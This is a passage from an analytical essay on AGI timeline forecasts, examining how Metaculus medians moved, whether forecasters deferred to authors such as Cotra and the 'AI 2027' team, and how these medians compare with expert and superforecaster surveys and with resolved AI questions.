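How the authors are grouped makes a large difference to the result. Consider a crowd in which everyone follows one of the five named authors, and Cotra has twice as many followers as each of the other four. If the authors' errors are independent, the crowd is worth 4.5 independent forecasters. If Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky always make the same errors, it is worth only 2. Even in a crowd of 1,900, having a third of the people think independently raises that number only to 4.5. These numbers are probably too low, because real followers mix several authors' views with their own and the three authors don't always agree.

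The respondents were volunteers who saw Clarke's post, and he didn't think they represented forum users in general. They may not have been Metaculus forecasters either. One commenter suspected that people exaggerated their independence, since admitting that you have no view of your own is uncomfortable even in an anonymous survey. Clarke had expected fewer people to answer "myself", and thought that people with their own views might have been keener to respond because having your own view is "cool".

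It's also hard to say where deferring stops and being persuaded starts. Clarke held that someone who examines an argument and accepts it isn't deferring, even if they would never have thought of it alone. But a commenter on his first post warned that people can fool themselves about this. They hear that AGI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons and think the reasons convinced them, when they just trusted the speaker. They may also hear only one side, because the speaker leaves out the counterarguments or has never come across them.

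Another commenter pointed out that people can also move away from a view because of who holds it. If a community has stopped taking the AI critic Gary Marcus seriously, his scepticism may make its members even more confident that AGI is near. This would correlate their errors just as much as deferring to the same person would.

Metaculus ranked low in the survey. Clarke put it with "everyone else", although he thought it arguably belonged a little higher. A commenter noted that the research group Epoch had given more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. So in this sample, at least, people were more likely to bring an author's date to Metaculus than to get their date from it.

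The survey answers date from the month before ChatGPT's release, and Kokotajlo has since co-written a much more famous forecast, so the same survey could produce a very different ranking today. The authors' posts suggest that they now share more of their evidence. On 6 November 2026, the day after METR reported on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) used that report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra now works at METR, though she wasn't involved in the report, and she thanked Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for comments. Four days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its authors' dates, with the METR report as the biggest single reason.

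Much of the agreement between Cotra and Kokotajlo comes from a single report, so their forecasts are not fully independent evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that several famous forecasts build on another METR measurement, the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to the article, internal OpenAI data show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work, and that this length is growing more slowly. If that's right, forecasters who trusted the same chart will all have dates that are too early.

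### Three forecasts that people remember

In her 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train an AI that could transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She began with several guesses at the computation this would take, based on the human brain, a human lifetime of learning, and all of evolution. She then projected the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms, and how much companies would spend. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

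In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He added up the gains from more computing power, better algorithms and changes that let models use more of their ability, such as tools and time to think. He judged that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

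"AI 2027," published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors. In it, AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Its summary lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among its sources. Alexander already reached many Metaculus users through his yearly contest.

Metaculus went on to build questions around the scenario. In June 2025, Williams announced a series on the scenario's claims about AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight, and thanked the scenario's authors for their input (*Forecast AI 2027*, 2025). The series let sceptics bet against the scenario, but it also directed forecasters' time to the scenario's milestones.

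### News, arguments and memorable numbers

When the median forecast moves after an essay comes out, the cause may be news that arrived at the same time rather than the essay. The essay's argument may also have persuaded people, or they may have drifted towards a number they remembered from it, whatever they thought of the reasoning.

These causes should affect forecasts differently. News should change the forecasts of people who never read the essay. An argument should change forecasts on some questions more than others, since an argument that AI research will speed up gives little reason to change a forecast of when a robot will be able to assemble a model car. A memorable number should draw both higher and lower forecasts towards it, even on questions it doesn't fit.

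"AI 2027" helps distinguish the influence of an argument from the influence of a date, because its title gives an earlier date than its authors expected. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, they thought a superhuman coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in their story. A reader who followed their reasoning would therefore have ended up with a later date than one who remembered only the title.

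An older case may be the best candidate for anchoring in the history of the medians. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* implies that the "weakly general" median was about 2051 in early 2020. Comments on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) put it at 2032 by August 2020 and 2047 by October 2021. OpenAI released GPT-3 just before the low point, which could easily explain the fall, but the rise is harder to explain. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), the writer Gwern noted that the stricter median had also moved later throughout 2021, when much research showed that larger models kept getting better.

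Cotra published her date of about 2050 in September 2020, just as this drift began. If her report caused it, forecasters were probably influenced more by the date than by her argument. She was forecasting an AI that could transform the economy, whereas the "weakly general" question is about one that can pass exams and play a video game, among other tests. Anyone persuaded by her reasoning should have expected the easier milestone well before 2050. But the only evidence for her report's influence is the timing, and one of Leong's commenters had a simpler explanation, that people lost patience when GPT-4 didn't appear.

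### The fall of spring 2022

In April 2022, the "weakly general" median dropped by about ten years within a couple of weeks. Leong's posts record part of the drop. Scott Alexander discussed the drop in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) has readings from a blogger who checked the median repeatedly.

| Date of reading | "Weakly general" median |
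|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 |

Alexander lists three advances that could explain the April fall, all from a period of about ten days: DALL-E 2, which made pictures; PaLM, a powerful language model; and Chinchilla, which showed that companies had been training their models inefficiently. But he found it odd that they had halved the forecast time remaining until AGI, because he could think of four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade.

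Alexander also suspected that a LessWrong essay had influenced the forecasts. At the start of April, Yudkowsky had written there that he expected AI to kill everyone and that people should aim to die with dignity. Many AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, and Alexander worried about an information cascade in what he called "an insular group". He counted himself among the people who were "kind of panicky".

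Alexander pointed out that the essay contained almost nothing new about when AGI would arrive. If it did move the median, it did so without a new argument or a memorable date, perhaps by making AGI feel closer or just by sending frightened people to the question page. Arguments do sometimes move Metaculus forecasts, though. Alexander mentions that a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off had shifted the forecast on a related question by a few percent.

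One of Leong's commenters asked whether old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had joined with earlier dates. The number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in the last few days alone. Under the e^√n recency weights, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts have about 87% of the weight, and the newest 24 have half. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, those 70 forecasts would all be from newcomers, who could have caused the whole fall by themselves.

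This doesn't show what brought the newcomers. Those who came because of PaLM were responding to evidence about AI, while those who came because of the essay were mostly responding to Yudkowsky's mood. Both groups probably expected AGI sooner than people who didn't visit.

The median was also very volatile because so few forecasts held most of the weight. The blogger saw it move from November to June 2032 in under three hours on 19 April. According to a comment on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, the stricter question's median was 2045 on 20 April. It was 2036 at one point in July and back up to 2043 in September, though no AI development that summer obviously justified adding seven years.

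The later falls in the table look more like responses to news. In May 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm, which is close to what the "weakly general" question requires. GPT-4 came out ten days before the March 2023 reading. ChatGPT's effect is harder to see. It had been out for nine days when the blogger checked in December 2022, and he concluded that it had changed the forecast little, if at all. He had last checked in July, so he couldn't tell how much of the 17-month fall since then had come in those nine days.

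People also disagreed about when the trend in the stricter median changed. Gwern saw the break in December 2021, before any of the 2022 models or Yudkowsky's essay. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month. A third drew a straight line through the median's whole history and found that the forecast date would equal the current date in October 2025. A line through only the forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. Both dates have now passed without the question resolving, so extrapolating a median's movements seems a poor way to forecast AGI.

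### The year of "AI 2027"

The stricter median was about 2033 in both March 2023 and late 2025, but it moved in between. Wiblin gives it as July 2031 at the start of 2025, and Metaculus had it at April 2030 on 22 February. The table also includes the "weakly general" median from a copy of Anthony's question page dated 21 December 2024, and a February 2026 reading from Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of Metaculus pages.

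| Date of reading | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | July 2031 |
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Late 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| Late January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

"AI 2027" appeared between the second and third rows. Over that interval, the "weakly general" median moved from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, but the stricter one moved three years further from 2027. If the title had anchored forecasters, both should have moved towards 2027. The stricter median's earlier fall, from July 2031 to April 2030, came before the scenario was published. OpenAI's first reasoning models had recently impressed a lot of people, and that excitement may have led to both the fall and the scenario's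 popularity.

Some of the movement towards later dates comes simply from time passing. In December 2024, forecasters put a 25% probability on a "weakly general" system arriving before September 2025. If that month arrives and no system has qualified, they should move that 25% to later dates. The new median is then the date that previously had 62.5% of the probability before it, in early 2028. The actual median in late 2025 was slightly earlier than this, so forecasters hadn't become more pessimistic about progress.

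On the stricter question, the passage of time explains less of the shift. If about a tenth of the February probability lay before October 2025, removing it would have moved the median from April 2030 to about the middle of 2031. The other two years or so of the shift must have come from news, persuasion or a change in who was forecasting.

Wiblin gave technical reasons for expecting slower progress. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and had hoped the skill would carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and companies couldn't keep increasing thinking time at the same rate without far more chips. But Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in this reasoning.

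Prominent forecasters became more cautious too. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he hadn't seen the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible for that year. He now thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would in most cases need a breakthrough. His forecast and the Metaculus median moved in the same direction for reasons that anyone following AI could see, so the Metaculus forecasters weren't necessarily copying him.

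The scenario could still have had an effect. The stricter median might have reached 2035 without it, or might have dipped in April 2025 and recovered by the autumn. A reading in February and another eight months later can't rule out either possibility.

The mood among people who talk about AI seems to swing more than the median forecast does. In February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released strong new models on the same day, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described a complete reversal in mood since January and attributed part of it to "hype feeding on itself". Over those weeks, the median for the stricter question moved seven months earlier, from November 2033 to April 2033. Either the forecasters were calmer than the commentators, or many forecasters hadn't updated yet.

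### Did the crowd follow the authors?

"AI 2027" has changed its published dates several times, so another way to look for deference is to check whether the medians moved with them.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. By spring, the team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had partly reversed this change, moving Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The reasons for the earlier date included a new version of METR's task measurements and results for three recent models.

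Between late 2025 and July 2026, the stricter Metaculus median also moved earlier, by eight months, about half as far as Kokotajlo's. The "weakly general" median moved later by nine months. A crowd that took its dates from him would probably have moved both medians in the same direction.

The timing in the autumn fits even less well, because the crowd made its biggest move of the year before Kokotajlo and his co-authors announced theirs. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team's dates had become only slightly earlier. The stricter median fell by about two years between July and 26 October. Kokotajlo and his co-authors announced that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only after METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030.

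Forecasters had other evidence by October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had already estimated, in its late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. In his other post, thezvi thought the authors had moved in the right direction but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. Forecasts made on Metaculus after 10 November would show whether users there did the same.

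The forecast dates for different milestones are less consistent than they would be if most forecasters had adopted a single author's story. In October, the Metaculus median for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. A commenter had noticed a similar mismatch in March 2023. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about the gap, but someone who had taken their whole timeline from "AI 2027" would be unlikely to expect superintelligence before general AI.

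None of this is a proper test, because the authors and the crowd were forecasting different events. An AI company might replace its programmers long before anyone puts a single system through all the tests in the "weakly general" question. Kokotajlo could then move his date earlier while a Metaculus user who agreed with him about everything moved theirs later. The readings are also months apart, and new models, essays and forecasters appeared during each gap.

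Daily data would solve some of these problems. Metaculus could separate how much of each movement came from existing forecasters changing their minds and how much came from new forecasters joining, which would answer the question Leong's commenter asked in 2022. It could also compare the curves people drew in the weeks before and after "AI 2027". If the title was an anchor, more of the new curves should have peaked in 2027 on both questions, even among people who had previously expected an earlier date for weakly general AI. If the argument persuaded people, forecasts on the stricter question should have moved more, and some forecasters should have preferred 2028, as the authors did.

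Daily data wouldn't help much when an essay and a new AI model appear in the same week, which happens often because new models prompt people to write. Revisions that come from rethinking are more informative. The December 2025 forecasting model is a good example, since much of its change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The stricter median moved five months later between late 2025 and the end of January. Even if all of that was deference, the crowd moved only about a tenth as far as the forecasting model did. Deference would be a likely explanation if the median moved in the days after the post, but a steady drift over the whole winter would suggest another cause.

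## What pools recruited in other ways forecast

If the Metaculus medians depend on who chooses to answer, people recruited differently should give different dates for the same event. Other groups do give different dates, usually later ones, but surveys have rarely covered the same event in the same month.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, assuming it arrives by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) covers people who had published at top AI venues. Their median was 2042, but they answered in December 2024.

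All of these dates are at least 11 years later than November 2030, the Metaculus median for general AI in October 2026. The gap could come from when people answered, which question they answered, or who they were.

### Timing and wording

Differences in when the forecasts were made explain little of the gap between Metaculus and the institute's panel. In spring 2026, the Metaculus median was around the beginning of 2033, 17 years before the experts' date and 14 years before the superforecasters'. It has since moved about two years earlier.

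Timing may matter more for the AI researchers, because their views had been changing quickly. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a combined forecast of 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 figure. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported 2047 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from a survey in October 2023. The next survey, 14 months later, gave 2042. If the forecasts had kept moving at that last rate, they would have reached about 2034 by October 2026, which would remove most of the gap. But the change may well have slowed or reversed, as it did among Metaculus forecasters in 2025.

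The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance, whereas the Metaculus median includes very late arrivals. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median would be around 2057. That would make the gap with Metaculus in spring 2026 nearer 25 years than 17. Both figures are approximate, because they treat the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast.

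The definitions also differ a great deal. The institute counts a commercial system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's stricter question requires a system to pass a handful of tests, one of which involves a robot. A system could pass all of them and still do legal work poorly, which would rule it out under the institute's definition.

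More than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel must also agree that AGI exists, so panelists have to forecast each other's judgments as well as AI. This kind of question is easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel's early results, needed a correction because the institute had presented some answers as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the question had asked what share of panelists would say that progress had been rapid. Someone who was certain that 23% would say so would answer 23%, even if they saw no chance of a majority.

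Wording alone can move a median by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. A gap of 17 or 25 years between pools that answered different questions is therefore weak evidence of selection.

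### The same question on the same day

The best comparison comes from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares their final forecasts, from 31 October 2022, with that day's Metaculus medians.

The tournament asked when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

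- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- answer questions across many fields of expertise
- solve interview-level programming problems
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

The first three tests resemble parts of Metaculus's stricter question, without its robot test. The game comes from the "weakly general" question.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
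|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | General AI, including the robot test | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | The tournament's four tests | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | The tournament's four tests | 2060 |

Metaculus users would probably have put the tournament's event no later than 2040, because it didn't need a robot and they expected a system that could learn the game to exist by 2028. The superforecasters' date was therefore about 20 years or more later than the Metaculus crowd's on almost the same question, and the experts' date was at least six years later.

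The Metaculus median was volatile that year, but even its April value of 2045 was 15 years earlier than the superforecasters' date. The small number of superforecasters who answered, 32 to 34, doesn't explain the gap either. If their individual dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, chance differences in who took part would typically move their median by about four years.

So forecasts in 2022 depended heavily on who answered. It's less clear whether the groups differed in knowledge or in temperament. Like the tournament's superforecasters, members of the forecasting team Samotsvety had excellent records, but they had followed AI more closely. In January 2023, they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, which implies a median in the early 2040s. The superforecasters had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 21%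 chance that he would by 2050.

Those events aren't identical, and ChatGPT came out between the two sets of forecasts. Still, a difference between 1% and 31% is hard to attribute to forecasting skill. Samotsvety's members may have learned something from following AI, or they may have followed it because they already expected AGI soon.

In the tournament, AI expertise made no visible difference to the forecasts. The nine AI specialists who gave a date had a median of 2046, the same as for all 23 or 24 experts. The other experts studied subjects such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but many of the experts overall shared a community. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nine specialists are too few to rule out an effect of expertise, but these figures fit the idea that social circles influence forecasts.

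Another near-match comes from around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* roughly characterises one pool of forecasters as "junior AI professionals" whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030. AI Impacts uses the same term in its surveys of published AI researchers, whose median at about that time was 2042. If both groups understood the term the same way, their medians were 12 years apart. The median on Metaculus's stricter question was then July 2031, much closer to the junior professionals' median than to the published researchers'. Critics of Metaculus would predict this, although its question was different.

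In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the general public the same questions. Two of the questions were about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
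| Year when AI will complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months, but the public expected eight-hour tasks nine years later than the superforecasters did. Anyone can roughly extend a recent chart to the end of the year. Forecasting further ahead requires a view about how long the trend will last, so a group's general outlook can affect the answer more.

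The superforecasters' forecast was also 14 years later than the experts' on the 2022 question about advanced AI, but three years earlier on the 2026 question about AGI. The expert groups were different, since the 2022 tournament drew heavily on people who worked on existential risk, while the 2026 panel included many economists and highly cited computer scientists. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters also raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a scale that goes up to 10, about twice as much as the experts did. Knowing that a pool consists of superforecasters is therefore not enough to predict whether its dates will be early or late.

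### Months of argument

If two groups disagree because one has evidence that the other hasn't seen, talking to each other should bring them closer. The tournament gave experts and superforecasters four months of structured discussion and rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the two groups' forecasts for the date of advanced AI were still 14 years apart. Hadshar reports that they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

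In 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They all discussed the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, which depends partly on when AGI arrives. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

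Some participants may have stubbornly kept their positions, especially once they knew which side they were on. But a disagreement that survives this much discussion is more likely to come from different starting assumptions than from missing evidence. One tournament team wrote that its members differed mainly over whether to project very recent trends or take the long view, which was that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Both sides knew about the recent models and the old failures, but disagreed about which were the better guide.

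Using the same model didn't remove the disagreement either. Hadshar describes an analysis that put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's biological anchors model, while keeping Cotra's own estimate of the computation that transformative AI would require. The superforecasters' inputs gave about a 20% chance that this much computation would be affordable by 2050, compared with about 46% using Cotra's 2020 inputs.

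Metaculus users may also share this kind of starting assumption. If nearly all of them trust recent trends, more debate among them is unlikely to expose a mistake in that approach, because few of them disagree with it. The same is true of a group in which nearly everyone relies on long-run history.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters usually expected similar progress, but that forecasters who broadly agreed often had very different reasons. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without extra staff. This kind of agreement is more reassuring than agreement among people who all extrapolated from the same chart.

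### Selection in the other pools

The other pools also have selection effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute recruited from lists of about 4,000 leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and paid participants up to $2,000 a year. About 7% of the people listed completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers but only 3.5% for people in the AI industry.

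Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined these ties broadly, including anyone working on AI safety. To correct for the imbalance, it gave these respondents less weight, and it made similar adjustments for age, education and employment at leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues say the weighting made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three surveys.

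But this check could have missed a large difference in views. If people with ties to effective altruism expected AGI 20 years earlier than everyone else, cutting their share of the weight from 28% to 14% would make the average date only 2.8 years later. The weights also can't correct for traits that the institute didn't measure. If economists who think AI is overhyped tend to ignore the invitation, giving more weight to the economists who accepted won't make up for the missing sceptics.

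Self-selection was much less of a problem among the superforecasters, since the institute invited 67 and 60 took part. But they had all qualified through accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, and many share the habit of starting from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars, which happen regularly. AGI has no precedent, so forecasters have to choose a looser comparison, such as past failed predictions about AI, and those who choose the same one risk making the same error.

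Sixty superforecasters might still provide nearly as much independent evidence as a far larger crowd. If the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.3 in both groups, the 60 superforecasters are equivalent to 3.2 independent forecasters and 1,900 Metaculus users to 3.3. Metaculus's size helps mainly if its users' errors are much less correlated than that.

AI Impacts' respondents were also volunteers. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. But according to Murphy and colleagues, the researchers who responded to the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. AI Impacts has also argued that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. If both effects persist, a more representative group might give a date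 later than 2042, which would widen the gap with Metaculus.

The pools aren't completely independent of one another, either. Members of the institute's panel can compare their forecasts with other participants' once the institute publishes the results, so they may follow one another in later surveys. In the 2022 tournament, one team suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, which it said had "a solid track record of accuracy". If superforecasters followed this advice, it pulled their dates towards Metaculus's 2040, and their median of 2060 might otherwise have been even later.

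## Shared errors on questions that have resolved

In 2022, Metaculus users and superforecasters gave dates about 20 years apart for almost the same AI milestone. At least one group must be wrong by about ten years or more, but nobody can tell which until the milestone arrives. For now, the best evidence of shared errors comes from smaller AI questions that have resolved.

### The crowd's accuracy on AI

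In March 2023, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across Metaculus's resolved yes-or-no questions. In the site's "artificial intelligence" category it was 0.237, close to the score of 0.25 from always answering 50%. AI was a weak category but not an outlier, since most category averages fell between 0.04 and 0.30.

That category held only a few dozen resolved questions. Two months later, Metaculus published a review that combined four AI categories.

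| Resolved AI questions | Community prediction | Weighted aggregate | Know-nothing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 questions about a number or date (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole probability curve by averaging the Brier scores of every statement of the form "the answer will be at most x". Lower scores are better. The no-knowledge baseline in the second row spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range, so it is fairly easy to beat. The weighted aggregate gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0 or 100%.

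Metaculus objected to critics who called its AI forecasts "near chance". Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on a question where the true probability is between 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated outcomes that matched the crowd's probabilities, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The AI questions may just have been hard, but 64 questions are too few to rule out a moderate shared bias.

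The crowd did worse further ahead, as these Brier scores from 2023 show (with the number of questions in brackets).

| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |

A year ahead, the community prediction on AI was no better than always answering 50%. The weighted aggregate did better on the same 13 questions, scoring 0.107. If every forecaster had made the same errors, giving some of them more weight couldn't have helped, so the better forecasters apparently had information that the median didn't reflect. But 13 questions is a very small sample. The advantage was much smaller on the 64 questions in the review, and the weighted aggregate did slightly worse than the median on numbers and dates.

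### Which way the misses ran

If Metaculus users expect AGI early because they share an enthusiasm for AI, they should also have expected too much progress on the questions that have resolved. The earliest check, Dillon's (2021) *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found a hint of this in 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did.

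If the outcomes were independent, a total of 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. But as Dillon pointed out, AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together. A correlation of just 0.05 between outcomes would raise the chance to about 12%. Half of the questions had less than 11 weeks to run, so they hardly tested anyone's view of where AI was heading.

On 16 questions with numerical answers, eight results were in the direction of faster or less safe progress than the crowd had forecast, and eight were in the opposite direction. Only two results fell within the middle half of the crowd's range, where about eight should have been. The forecasters were overconfident, but their errors didn't favor either direction. One of the bigger misses happened because bitcoin miners had driven up the price of graphics chips.

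Of the seven date questions that had resolved, six were about events that came earlier than the crowd's median. This sample makes the crowd look too cautious because events that come late are still missing from it. Dillon therefore counted the unresolved questions too. The crowd had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the count. Its probabilities implied that at least about six would have happened, but only four had. Judging AGI forecasters by the milestones reached so far risks the same bias.

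Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in the weighted aggregate, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

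Some of those questions had little to do with AI, such as a set about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto also found that accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters. Shared errors would produce this result, but the crowds only ranged from 25 to 100 people, so any improvement may have been too small to see.

The pools with later AGI dates have erred more consistently in one direction, underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general. According to the institute's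 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Language models did much better than forecasters expected on tests of competition mathematics, exam knowledge and reading.

Forecasters hired through the company Hypermind had already made the same mistake. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that in the first year, scores on mathematics and exam questions were in the far upper tail of their forecasts. Its author and the experts he had talked to had also expected lower scores.

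The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel seems to have underestimated AI progress again. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the median expert had still expected it to take five years.

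The pool of junior AI professionals whose median date for human-level AI was 2030 did better on benchmarks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes their survey, taken between November 2024 and January 2025, in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A writer at Planned Obsolescence, an AI blog, reported similar errors in her own answers, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

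That is almost the reverse of Prieto's pattern, in which benchmark results exceeded expectations and economic measures fell slightly short. Correcting the 2025 forecasts based on the 2023 results would have made them worse.

### What this suggests about early dates

This record is evidence against dismissing the Metaculus dates as an echo of excited essays. If the forecasters had absorbed an exaggerated view of AI, they should have overestimated benchmark scores, but in the 2019 tournament they underestimated them. The superforecasters, who gave much later dates for advanced AI, were more surprised by progress than the experts in their tournament. Some of the gap between Metaculus and other pools could therefore exist because Metaculus forecasters were better informed.

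It could also reflect a shared belief that was right about benchmarks but wrong about AGI. A system can pass an exam without being able to do the job it is meant to test for. Forecasters who assume that systems able to pass the exam will soon be able to do the job could predict exam scores well for years and still be decades off on AGI.

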